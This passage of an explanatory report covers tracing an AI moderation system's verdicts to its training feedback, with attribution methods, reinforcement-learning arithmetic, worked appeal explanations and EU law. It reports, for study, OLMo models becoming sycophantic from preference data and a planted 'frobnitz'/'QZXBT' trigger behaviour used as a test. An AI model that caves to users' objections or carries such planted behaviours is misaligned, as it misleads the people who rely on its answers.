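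The random samples are weaker evidence for a diffuse cause than they seem. If 3,000 pairs had caused all the sycophancy, a random 29% of the data would still contain about 870 of them, which might be enough to produce it. The argument therefore depends on the failed attempts to find influential pairs. One of those attempts used a weaker version of the behaviour vector, which took the activations for the new response from the trained model. In Xiao and Aranguri's tests, adding that version to the starting model's activations produced harmful responses 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the stronger version. A diffuse cause is still the most plausible explanation, particularly because changing the models that wrote the responses changed the result so much.

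The rise in sycophancy also depended on how the user objected. When the user named a particular wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% of the time afterwards. The preference data therefore explains why the model gives in to vague objections but not why it gives in to specific ones. The study trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on only one kind of question. Larger models may learn sycophancy differently.

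### Deciding whether to name labels

Moderators' labels could have a diffuse effect too. Suppose the platform has 40,000 labels on spam, insults and scams, and none on joking threats. The moderators were slightly stricter than the starting model about everything, and training raised the probability of flagging the leftovers joke from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose every label contributed equally to the change in log-odds.

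Removing any 1,000 labels would lower the probability only to 0.595. Lowering it to 0.5 would require removing 20,000 labels, and any 20,000 would do, so the question of which labels caused the flag has no useful answer. A true explanation would have to describe what the labels have in common, which is that moderators were stricter than the starting model. Correcting individual labels wouldn't help much, but new guidelines might.

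The engineer can find out which situation she is in by retraining without the top-ranked labels, then comparing the result with retraining without the same number of random labels. If there is little difference, the cause may be diffuse, or the ranking may be poor. She should therefore also try removing whole groups, such as every label on a threat or every label made under one version of the guidelines, again with random controls.

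| What changes the verdict | What the explanation should name |
|---|---|
| Removing a few particular labels | Those labels |
| Removing one kind of label, though no few labels matter | That kind of label |
| Removing a large share of the labels, whichever they are | What the labels have in common |
| Starting from a different model, but not removing labels | The starting model |

Even a successful ranking doesn't show how many of the pairs to count as responsible. Xiao and Aranguri's scores formed a roughly bell-shaped curve centred near zero, with no clear break between responsible pairs and the rest. For OLMo 2, it makes more sense to name a kind of label, "pairs in which GPT-4o preferred a harmful answer to a refusal", than to list 30,000 pairs. For sycophancy in OLMo 3, even a kind of label would be too specific, and the best available answer is to name the two models that wrote so many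 of the responses.

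## Following the feedback through reinforcement learning

Removing preference pairs from OLMo 2's training data showed their effect on the policy directly, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. On a platform that does use a reward model, the policy learns from the scores of its own rollouts, so what it learns depends partly on what it already does. An engineer could therefore know exactly which labels produced the reward gap on the leftovers joke without knowing whether the system flags the joke.

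### From the reward gap to the flag probability

In an idealised case, she can calculate the missing step. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, write the penalty for leaving the starting model as a deduction from each rollout's reward:

net reward = reward model's score − β × ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

The deduction grows as the policy gives a verdict more often than the starting model did. For a verdict that the policy gives less often, the deduction turns into a bonus. The best possible policy is the one at which "flag" and "allow" earn the same net reward, because until then it would still help to shift some probability to the verdict that earns more. Setting the two net rewards equal and rearranging gives the rule that showed the effect of merging moderators' votes:

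policy odds of "flag" = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The twelve labels on joking threats, nine of them "flag", give a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, between "flag" and "allow". If the starting model is evenly split and β is 1, the policy's odds of "flag" to "allow" become 3 to 1, which is a flag probability of 0.75. If the score for "allow" is set to zero, the total is 1.10 − 0.41 for "flag" and 0 + 0.69 for "allow", which is 0.69 in both cases.

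Here is the flag probability for the same reward gap with other starting models and other values of β:

| Starting probability of "flag" | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 (even odds) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The same labels can produce different policies. If the starting model was evenly split between "flag" and "allow" and β is 1, the policy flags the joke as often as the moderators preferred, three times in four. Halving β squares the moderators' odds of 3 to 1, so the policy flags nine times in ten. If the starting model leaned far enough towards "allow", the policy still allows the joke at β = 1 (assuming it returns the more probable verdict), although three-quarters of the labels were "flag".

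β therefore works as a hidden majority rule. From starting odds of 1 to 4, the policy flags the joke at β = 1 only if more than 80% of the labels favour "flag". At β = 0.5, two-thirds is enough. The moderators probably never saw this setting, and the engineer who chose it was probably thinking about keeping training stable.

The starting model and β also determine which labels made a difference. Deleting team A's four "flag" labels cuts the reward gap to 0.51, regardless of the starting model or β. From an even start with β at 1, the flag remains after the deletion. From a start of 0.2 with β at 0.5, the flag probability falls from 0.69 to 0.41 and the flag disappears.

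On a logarithmic scale the contributions add up:

ln(policy odds) = ln(starting odds) + reward gap / β

With a starting probability of 0.2 and β set to 0.5, this is −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81, which gives the probability of 0.69. The 2.20 comes from both the moderators, who supplied 1.10, and the developer, who doubled it by choosing β. A fair account of the flag would name the starting model, the labels and the value of β.

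### How real training departs from the ideal

The formula describes where training would end if it ran until nothing more could improve, but engineers stop earlier. Shu and colleagues made five passes through their training questions and cut an update short if the policy had moved too far from the one that generated the rollouts.

PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits the change in each round by clipping. Once the probability of a well-rewarded verdict has risen by a set fraction within a round, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. With a limit of 20%, there is no benefit to raising a flag probability of 0.2 above 0.24 in the first round. Reaching 0.69 would take seven such rounds, and a policy trained for only three would still allow the joke.

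The penalty may also differ from the one in the formula. Meta's engineers set β to zero for their moderation models. The formula then has no finite answer, because any reward gap in favour of "flag", however small, pushes the probability towards 1 for as long as training continues. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of PPO that penalises movement away from the policy that generated the current round's rollouts. This limits how far the policy moves in each round, but it can still drift a long way from the starting model over many rounds.

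Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another common algorithm, can discard the strength of the moderators' preference. It generates several rollouts for the same post, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the policy gives one "flag" and three "allow" verdicts on a joking threat, a reward gap of 1.10 gives the "flag" rollout an adjusted reward of about 1.73 and each "allow" about −0.58. A gap of 0.10 gives the same adjusted rewards, so a bare majority of moderators would change this policy as much as a unanimous vote would.

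If all four verdicts agree, there is no difference to learn from and the group has no effect. For the coded insults that the starting model almost never flags, all four verdicts would agree in 99.6% of groups.

The formula also treats each post separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Comparing the formula's prediction with the actual change can therefore suggest whether training on other posts affected a given post. Suppose the reward gap on the joke is 1.10, β is 0.5, and training raised the flag probability from 0.2 to 0.95. The log-odds rose by 4.3, about twice the 2.2 that the formula predicts, so the reward for flagging this post is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The policy may have carried over what it learned from real threats. Tracing only the joke's reward gap back to labels would miss the labels behind the extra rise.

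### Which labels, and which rollouts

An engineer who asks what trained the policy to flag the joke could be looking for labels or for rollouts, and the rollouts may be on posts that no moderator read. The user who wrote the joke would learn nothing about the moderators from seeing one of these rollouts unless the engineer also explained its score.

In principle she could combine the two. Suppose training raised the log-odds of flagging the joke by 2.2, with 1.2 coming from rollouts on posts about strangling flatmates and 1.0 from rollouts on insults. If team A's labels produced half of the reward gap on the strangling posts and none of the gap on the insults, they account for roughly 0.6 of the rise. She could use influence functions on the reward model to estimate how the labels affected the rollouts' scores. The estimate would be rough, because different rewards would also have led the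 policy to generate different rollouts. Under GRPO it could be badly wrong, because halving a reward gap may change nothing.

Researchers have focused on the rollouts. The rewards in their experiments come from a toxicity classifier, a check on the final answer or a planted bonus, so none of the experiments traces a behaviour back to a labeler.

### Scoring the rollouts within one round

Training on a rollout changes the policy, which then generates the next round's rollouts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this circularity by examining one round at a time, when the rollouts are fixed. They choose a target, such as the log-probability of a particular action. For each rollout, they take the dot product of the target's gradient and the gradient of the rollout's training loss, much as an influence function does but without the Hessian. The sign of the product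 shows whether learning from that rollout pushed the policy towards the target or away from it.

For the leftovers joke, the target would be the log-probability of "flag". Hu and colleagues' results in a driving simulator suggest that the engineer would have to choose the round carefully. They tracked how a policy learned to slow down when close behind another car. In early rounds, the top-ranked records paired slowing down with a good result, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from similar situations on the road. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise.

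A moderation policy might behave similarly. If so, rollouts from an early round could point to any rewarded "flag", including flags on spam, and rollouts from the last round could point to nothing in particular. The middle rounds would be the most informative about jokes.

Hu and colleagues also used the scores to improve training. Before each update, they dropped some of the records that worked against their second target, which stood for the policy's overall reward. In six games and simulations, training this way matched the ordinary policy's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random made training worse. The most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had misjudged how good an action was, such as by crediting a move away from the goal.

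Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model, to write less toxic continuations of short prompts, using a toxicity classifier's output as the reward. The filter removed about half of the rollouts in each round. Filtered training matched the result of ordinary training in a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time. This is good evidence that the filter's scores distinguish helpful rollouts from harmful ones on average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a high score doesn't imply that the policy would have behaved differently without the rollout.

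Shu and colleagues applied a similar idea to reasoning in a method called I-PPO. They took worked solutions that people would prefer and computed the gradient that would make the policy more likely to write them. They dropped from the update any rollouts whose gradients pointed the other way, and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores.

The tests used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning, with rewards for correct answers. I-PPO did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 settings. For example, Llama 3 8B answered 68.3% of school mathematics problems correctly with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% with ordinary PPO. Dropping half the rollouts at random, which was tested only on the smallest model, did worse than I-PPO.

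The rejected rollouts also looked worse. Among Llama's mathematics rollouts with correct answers, GPT-4o judged that 27% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. One rejected solution from the study reached the right answer by calculating that 24 − 30 = 6. But GPT-4o found no flaw in most of the rejected rollouts with correct answers, so a negative score is weak evidence against any one of them.

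If a platform adopted I-PPO, it would be harder to explain how human feedback shaped the model's behaviour. Suppose senior moderators wrote the preferred solutions. They would help decide which rollouts the policy learned from, even if they had labelled nothing for the reward model, and an audit of the labels alone would miss their influence.

Removing a rollout is also harder to define under GRPO, which is why Shu and colleagues preferred PPO. In the group with one "flag" and three "allow" verdicts, deleting the "flag" leaves three identical rewards, so the remaining rollouts stop having any effect too.

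### Following a rollout into later rounds

A score from a single round can be misleading about the finished policy. In a simulated Moon landing, Liu and colleagues found that some actions that steadied the lander looked harmful within their own round but improved the policy several rounds later. Their study, which shares several authors with *A Snapshot of Influence*, therefore defines a rollout's influence as the effect of removing it from one update and then continuing training, with the altered policy generating its own later rollouts.

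Their method estimates this without retraining. It calculates the small change in the parameters that removing the rollout would cause, then follows that change through each later update. The change can affect those updates in two ways. The altered parameters respond differently to the same rollouts, which they call the optimisation effect. The altered policy also generates different rollouts, which is the sampling effect.

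Liu and colleagues tested the predictions in two simulations of walking and running robots by removing sets of records and retraining for two rounds. The rank correlations between predicted and actual results were only 0.19 and 0.22, though the single-round method did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference in these simulations. It mattered more on FrozenLake, a small grid game, where the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single records was 0.69 when the sampling effect was included and 0.46 when it wasn't, although the second figure is imprecise.

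Correlations of about 0.2 are far too low to justify naming a particular rollout when answering an appeal. The method also sped up the toxicity training of GPT-Neo 2.7B more than threefold, but that speedup measures how useful the scores are for training. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the language model's scores with the effects of removing rollouts.

### Testing the scores on a planted behaviour

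In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026), an independent researcher, made that comparison possible for a language model by planting a behaviour with a known cause. He released the test as BehaviorTrace. In the test, he first showed Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model by current standards, ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". He then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, he gave a randomly chosen half of the rollouts a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

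To confirm that these rollouts mattered, Nautiyal used an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus continued throughout training. He removed the rewarded rollouts, retrained the model, and tested it on 20 prompts containing "frobnitz". The number of answers with "QZXBT" fell by seven, three and six with three random seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. With the first seed, about 65% of answers still contained the word after the removal, because the ten examples had already taught the model much of the behaviour that Nautiyal then deliberately rewarded.

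The attribution methods then had to find the rewarded rollouts in the main experiment. The table gives the share of each method's top picks that were right, where the number of picks equals the number of rewarded rollouts:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

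The result of more than four times chance is less impressive when compared with the second row. Ranking by gradient size uses no information about the behaviour, yet it did better than every targeted method on two of the three seeds. This is probably because groups with identical rewards produce no update in GRPO, while a bonus given to some rollouts in a group creates a difference in reward and so a large gradient. The methods were detecting the steps in which the model had learned something. They also had only one gradient for each step, shared by all its rollouts, so they couldn't identify which rollout within a step was responsible. Among the steps where the model had learned something early on, no method was much better than chance.

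Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The logs contained only codes derived from the text, so he generated new responses from a saved copy of the model. By then 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", and those without it were unusual for the model in every way. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned to their wording separated those with the string from those without it at least as well as the gradient methods did.

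After he corrected for this, the results varied between runs. On the three seeds, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. When he generated a fresh set of responses from the second model, the direction's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which he could no longer distinguish from guessing. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the test worked or that it did no better than guessing.

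One result was consistent across all three seeds. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone matched the target, as long as Nautiyal built the target from responses that contained the word. In a whole response, the other words obscure this signal. Our moderation system might have an advantage here because its entire output is one word. It would still face the problem with unusual responses, because once it flags nearly every joking threat, an "allow" is unusual whatever the reason for it.

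### A checklist for claims about rollouts

BehaviorTrace includes a checklist for anyone who claims to have traced a behaviour to rollouts. For the leftovers joke, it would require the engineer to:

- show that her method beats a ranking by gradient size alone;
- work out the best score any method could achieve, and check that it is well above chance;
- confirm that her gradients cover the parameters involved in the behaviour (an early version of BehaviorTrace recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which left out the planted word entirely);
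- build the target from real cases in which the system flagged such jokes;
- compare the method with a ranking by how probable each verdict was, and correct for that probability;
- repeat the analysis with several training seeds and several sets of generated verdicts.

These demands are sensible, and she can easily meet the first because she has already computed the gradients. But the experiment behind them covers only one small model, one algorithm without a KL penalty, and one planted word that a text search could have found. Only one targeted method was fully tested on separate rollouts. The explanation for why gradient size worked depends on how GRPO adjusts rewards, so PPO might give different results.

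The findings are also compatible with the gains from filtering. A filter acts on thousands of rollouts and helps if its scores are right somewhat more often than wrong. Identifying the rollouts behind one flag requires much more accuracy. Filtering also depends on the sign of each score, which can't be determined from gradient size.

### What the platform can claim about its policy

How much an engineer can establish depends on what the platform saved:

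| Saved material | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| Starting model and final policy | Whether training changed the verdict |
| Reward model and β | Whether the reward on this post could account for the size of the change |
| Copies of the policy from partway through | In which rounds the flag probability rose |
| Rollouts, with their text and scores | What the policy was learning from in those rounds |
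| Labels and the full training set-up | Whether the verdict changes when she retrains without certain labels |

With the first two rows, she can say that training raised the flag probability from 0.2 to 0.69, and that a reward gap of 1.10 is enough to explain the rise. If she has tested the labels' effect on the reward model, she can add that the labels widened the gap. To say that they changed the verdict, she first has to retrain the reward model without them and then retrain the policy, using several seeds. No current method justifies telling a user that a particular rollout taught the system to flag her joke.

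If the engineer had saved copies of the policy and its rollouts, she could run an experiment that takes less compute. Suppose the flag probability was 0.22 after round 40 and 0.65 after round 60. She could restart training from round 40, leave out the rewarded flags on joking threats, and let the policy generate new rollouts as it trained. For comparison, she would do a second run that left out the same number of other rewarded flags. Hu and colleagues did something similar for single rounds in their games, retraining from the start of the round without the records they had scored as harmful.

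She could use the same restart to test team A's labels by retraining the reward model without them and repeating rounds 41 to 60 with the new scores. If the probability then stayed near 0.22, the labels were probably necessary for the rise in those rounds. If it still reached 0.65, the labels might still have had an effect, because the policy from round 40 would already include any changes they had caused earlier.

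## Writing the explanation for users, moderators and auditors

An engineer who has compared and retrained models still has to put the result into words. "Moderators flagged posts like yours" and "Moderators taught the system to flag your post" may sound much the same to a user, but the second claim needs far more evidence. The platform can avoid slipping from one to the other by deciding in advance what each kind of evidence allows it to write:

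| What the platform has done | What it can write | What it can't yet claim |
|---|---|---|
| Counted the labels on similar posts | "Moderators preferred to flag 300 of 400 similar posts" | The labels affected the system |
| Compared the starting model with the final policy | "Training raised the probability of a flag from 0.20 to 0.69" | Particular labels were responsible |
| Estimated influence from gradients or activations | "We estimate that labels like these raised the score for flagging your post" | The verdict depended on them |
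| Retrained the reward model without the labels | "Without these labels, the score for flagging your post is lower" | The policy would have allowed the post |
| Retrained the reward model and the policy, with several seeds and random controls | "When we retrained the system without these labels, it allowed your post" | Any single label made the difference |

Denials need the same care. Platform B, whose starting model already flagged the joke, could write "Training on our moderators' choices did not change this verdict", but not "Our moderators' choices had no effect", because opposing effects might have cancelled out.

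### Three explanations of one flag

In this invented example, the system learned from 400 labels on joking threats. Moderators made 160 of them under version 4.1 of the guidelines and 240 under version 4.2, which told them not to guess at tone. An engineer has retrained the system without the 240 labels made under version 4.2. The auditor's statement comes first because the explanations for users and moderators are shorter versions of it.

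| Item | Statement to the auditor |
|---|---|
| Decision | The policy from run 9 gave the post a flag probability of 0.69 and hid it. The threshold is 0.5. The starting model gave 0.20. |
| Change considered | We deleted the 240 labels from version 4.2, then retrained the reward model and the policy from the same starting model, with β at 0.5 and new rollouts. |
| Runs | Five with all the labels and five without the 240, using the original seed and four new ones. |
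| Size of the effect | The average flag probability fell from 0.69 to 0.24, a drop of 0.45 (95% interval: 0.39 to 0.51). All five runs with the labels flagged the post, and all five without them allowed it. |
| Control | Deleting 240 of the 400 labels at random left the average at 0.68. |
| Side effects | The system flagged 471 of 500 serious threats with the labels and 468 without them. |
| Why moderators chose "flag" | They had flagged 54 of a random 60 of the 240 posts. Other moderators, who labelled the same 60 without the instruction about tone, flagged 33. |
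| Strength of the evidence | Strong for the 240 labels as a group. Moderate for the instruction, which we tested on only 60 posts. |
| Not tested | The effect of any single label or moderator, or of a new guideline, which would replace the labels instead of deleting them. |

The test on 60 posts matters because moderators may simply have seen nastier jokes after version 4.2 came in. Retraining can show that the labels changed the verdict, but not why moderators chose those labels.

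The moderation team needs less about the method and more about what to do next:

> The current system learned from 400 of your labels on joking threats. Under version 4.1 of the guidelines, you preferred "flag" on 84 of 160 posts. In version 4.2, we told you not to guess at tone, and you then preferred "flag" on 216 of 240. Those 240 labels changed how the system treats jokes. For example, it hid a post in which a user wrote "I'll murder my brother if he eats my leftovers again". We trained the system five times with the 240 labels and five times without them. The post's average flag probability was 69% with them and 24% without them, and the system hides anything above 50%. Removing 240 labels at random made almost no difference, so we are confident that these labels mattered as a group. We think the instruction about tone explains much of the change, because colleagues who labelled 60 of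 the same posts without it preferred "flag" on 33, where you had preferred it on 54. You applied the guideline as we wrote it. We did not test individual labels, and nobody will use this result to assess anyone's work. In version 4.3, we will ask you to allow a threat if its wording makes clear that it is a joke. We would like you to label the 240 posts again under the new text, without looking at your earlier choices, and to keep flagging any post you think is a real threat. We would also like to hear where the new wording is unclear before we train on the results.

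The user gets three sentences:

> A moderator has read your appeal and restored your post, which our automated system had hidden mainly because of the word "murder". We had told moderators not to guess whether a threat was a joke, and the system learned to flag jokes like yours from the choices they made under that instruction. We tested this by retraining the system with and without those choices. All five versions trained with them flagged your post, and all five trained without them allowed it.

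The outcome of the appeal comes first because it is what the user most wants to know. Counting versions also means she doesn't have to interpret a probability. If the platform had only counted labels, it would have to replace the last two sentences with something like "Moderators preferred to flag most of the similar posts we used in training, but we have not tested whether this affected yours."

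### Correcting an overclaim

Suppose an engineer calculates influence scores for the flag and finds that the label on the charger post ("I'll strangle my flatmate if she takes my charger again") ranks first. She looks up the record and writes, "Moderator M-0372 taught the system that jokes are threats."

The record doesn't support this. The label merged ten moderators' votes, three of them for "allow". M-0372 marked her preference as slight and noted that she couldn't guess at tone, so she hadn't decided that jokes are threats. The score is also only a small estimate. A corrected version for the auditor would be: "Label 20418 has the highest estimated influence on this flag. We estimate that deleting it would lower the reward gap from 1.10 to 1.09, which is too little to change the verdict." The user doesn't need to hear about this label.

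### What the law requires

In the European Union, a platform has to explain many of its moderation decisions. None of the main provisions clearly requires it to explain how training feedback influenced them:

| Provision | When it applies | What the explanation must cover | Does it reach training feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A platform hides, removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms | The facts, the rule and why the post breaks it, any automation, and ways to appeal | No, only the decision |
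| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The user complains about that decision | The reasons for the decision on the complaint | No, only the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with such effects | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | No, only the decision |

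The Council of the EU's text of the Digital Services Act requires the first notice to be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can use her rights to redress. Knowing that moderators had instructions not to guess at tone might help her write a better complaint, but Article 17 doesn't list such instructions among the things a notice must include. Article 15 comes closer by requiring annual reports on the training moderators receive and the error rates of automated tools, though not on how the moderators' choices shaped those tools.

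Under Article 20, the user can complain free of charge for at least six months. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, so the platform can't leave the leftovers appeal entirely to another model. The platform's reply must also mention out-of-court dispute settlement. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from Article 20.

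The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the leftovers joke, a similar explanation would show how far a minimal edit, such as replacing "murder" with "scold", would have changed the result.

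The words "actually applied" also imply that a plausible-sounding reason is not enough. The information the woman received had suggested that her credit was very good, and the court said the company must explain how the actual result came about.

A lawyer could argue that a rule the model learned from moderators is one of the principles the model applied. That would stretch the ruling, because the court was discussing how a system uses a person's own data, and the labels concern other people's posts. The user would first have to show that hiding one joke affected her significantly, which would be easier if the platform had suspended an account she used for work. If the platform objected that an answer would reveal trade secrets or moderators' personal data, it would have to give that information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

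These GDPR rules could change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on amending the regulation, but talks with the European Parliament won't begin until Parliament has agreed its own.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Content moderation is not on the list, so the article doesn't help our user.

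It is also doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains, and Article 86 falls under it. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Systems already on the market by that date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

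### Whether training examples help people

The law doesn't appear to require a feedback explanation, so the case for giving one depends largely on whether it helps. There is little evidence on this. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) interviewed machine-learning practitioners from several high-risk fields. They liked the idea of understanding a model through its training data, but developers and end-users had different priorities. That supports writing separate versions, though it doesn't show that any version works.

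*EUCA* (2021) describes the largest relevant experiment, in which Cai and colleagues gave explanations to 1,150 non-experts on an online drawing and guessing platform and measured their opinions. People who saw similar examples felt that they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples didn't always improve people's opinions, because they exposed the AI's limitations. The effect of similar examples is slightly worrying for appeals, since a user who sees several similar posts might feel that she understands a wrong decision and give up.

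Most methods for contesting decisions have not been tested with users. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) looks for the training data that someone would have to remove to change a model's decision. The study evaluated how well the method finds such data, but left testing whether people benefit from seeing it to future user studies.

A platform could run the missing experiment itself by adding the feedback explanation to a random half of its replies, then asking users to predict the system's verdict on a similar post. It would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a rise in correct predictions from 40% to 50%. It should also check whether the explanation made users with good grounds for a further complaint more likely to make one.

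### Objections to giving feedback explanations

Users who appeal mostly want their posts back and don't care about the training history. The platform shouldn't make a user wait while an engineer trains 15 models, and a moderator can restore an obvious joke without knowing why the system flagged it. Retraining is worth doing for a common kind of mistake, because one set of results can serve many appeals. Moderators and auditors need those results more than the user does, because they can change how the platform handles future jokes.

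Another worry is that people will use the explanation to evade moderation. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to edit hotel reviews so that a model became less confident in its verdict on whether they were fake. Crowdworkers got better at lowering BERT's confidence when they saw the general word weights of a simpler model that imitated it, but not when they saw highlights of the words that mattered in individual reviews.

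This suggests that describing in general what the system rewards is riskier than explaining one flag. The platform could show the full list of features only to auditors. But it can't reasonably hide that it allows obvious jokes, because users need to know the rules. Someone will add "lol" to a real threat, so the platform should test for that before it deploys the new system.

Feedback explanations could also shift blame from the company to its moderators. "Moderators taught the system to flag jokes" is true in our example, but it omits that the company told them not to guess at tone. The sample message therefore says "We had told moderators". It names no person or team, and the records that identify labelers stay restricted. The Digital Services Act is another reason not to name anyone, since it requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database without personal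 data.

False precision is the hardest problem, because users may not notice a bad explanation. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports randomised trials in which people predicted ages with a model's help. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, trust or understanding, and even faulty ones didn't significantly reduce trust.

A bad explanation can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions over three sessions, each with five training examples and a short test. Uninformative explanations made them worse at this than no explanation did. Both studies concerned images, so the results may not carry over to training labels, but they are a good reason for a platform not to rely on users to catch its errors. An auditor should check the evidence before the message goes out. If the platform has only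 a weak estimate, it would do better to explain the decision without mentioning the feedback.

### Acting on the explanation

A moderator should restore the joke straight away, unless the platform wants to prohibit jokes about murder, in which case it should keep the flag and state the rule clearly. Any further fix depends on why the system flagged the joke. If engineers test 29 similar jokes and the system allows them all, reversing this one flag is probably enough, because changing the training data for a single post could do more harm than good.

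Correcting labels is the right remedy when moderators have misapplied the guidelines, but it may not change the verdict. Suppose an auditor finds that 20 of the 300 "flag" labels on joking threats are mistakes. With the same starting model and β, correcting them would lower the flag probability on the leftovers joke from 0.69 to about 0.58, and the system would still hide it. Reversing the verdict would take 34 corrections.

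In our example, most of the labels followed the guideline, so the platform has to change the guideline. If moderators relabelled the 240 posts under version 4.3 and preferred "flag" on only 72 of them, the flag probability should fall to about 0.09. That is lower than the 0.24 the engineer measured after deleting the labels, because the new "allow" labels would reduce the probability further. The calculation is idealised, so she would still have to retrain the system and check that it catches real threats. Until the new version is ready, the platform could send joking threats to moderators instead of hiding them automatically.

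The same 240 labels have probably led the model to hide other people's jokes, and many of those people won't have appealed. The engineer already has five models trained without the labels. She can run recently hidden posts through one of them and ask moderators to review the ones it would allow.
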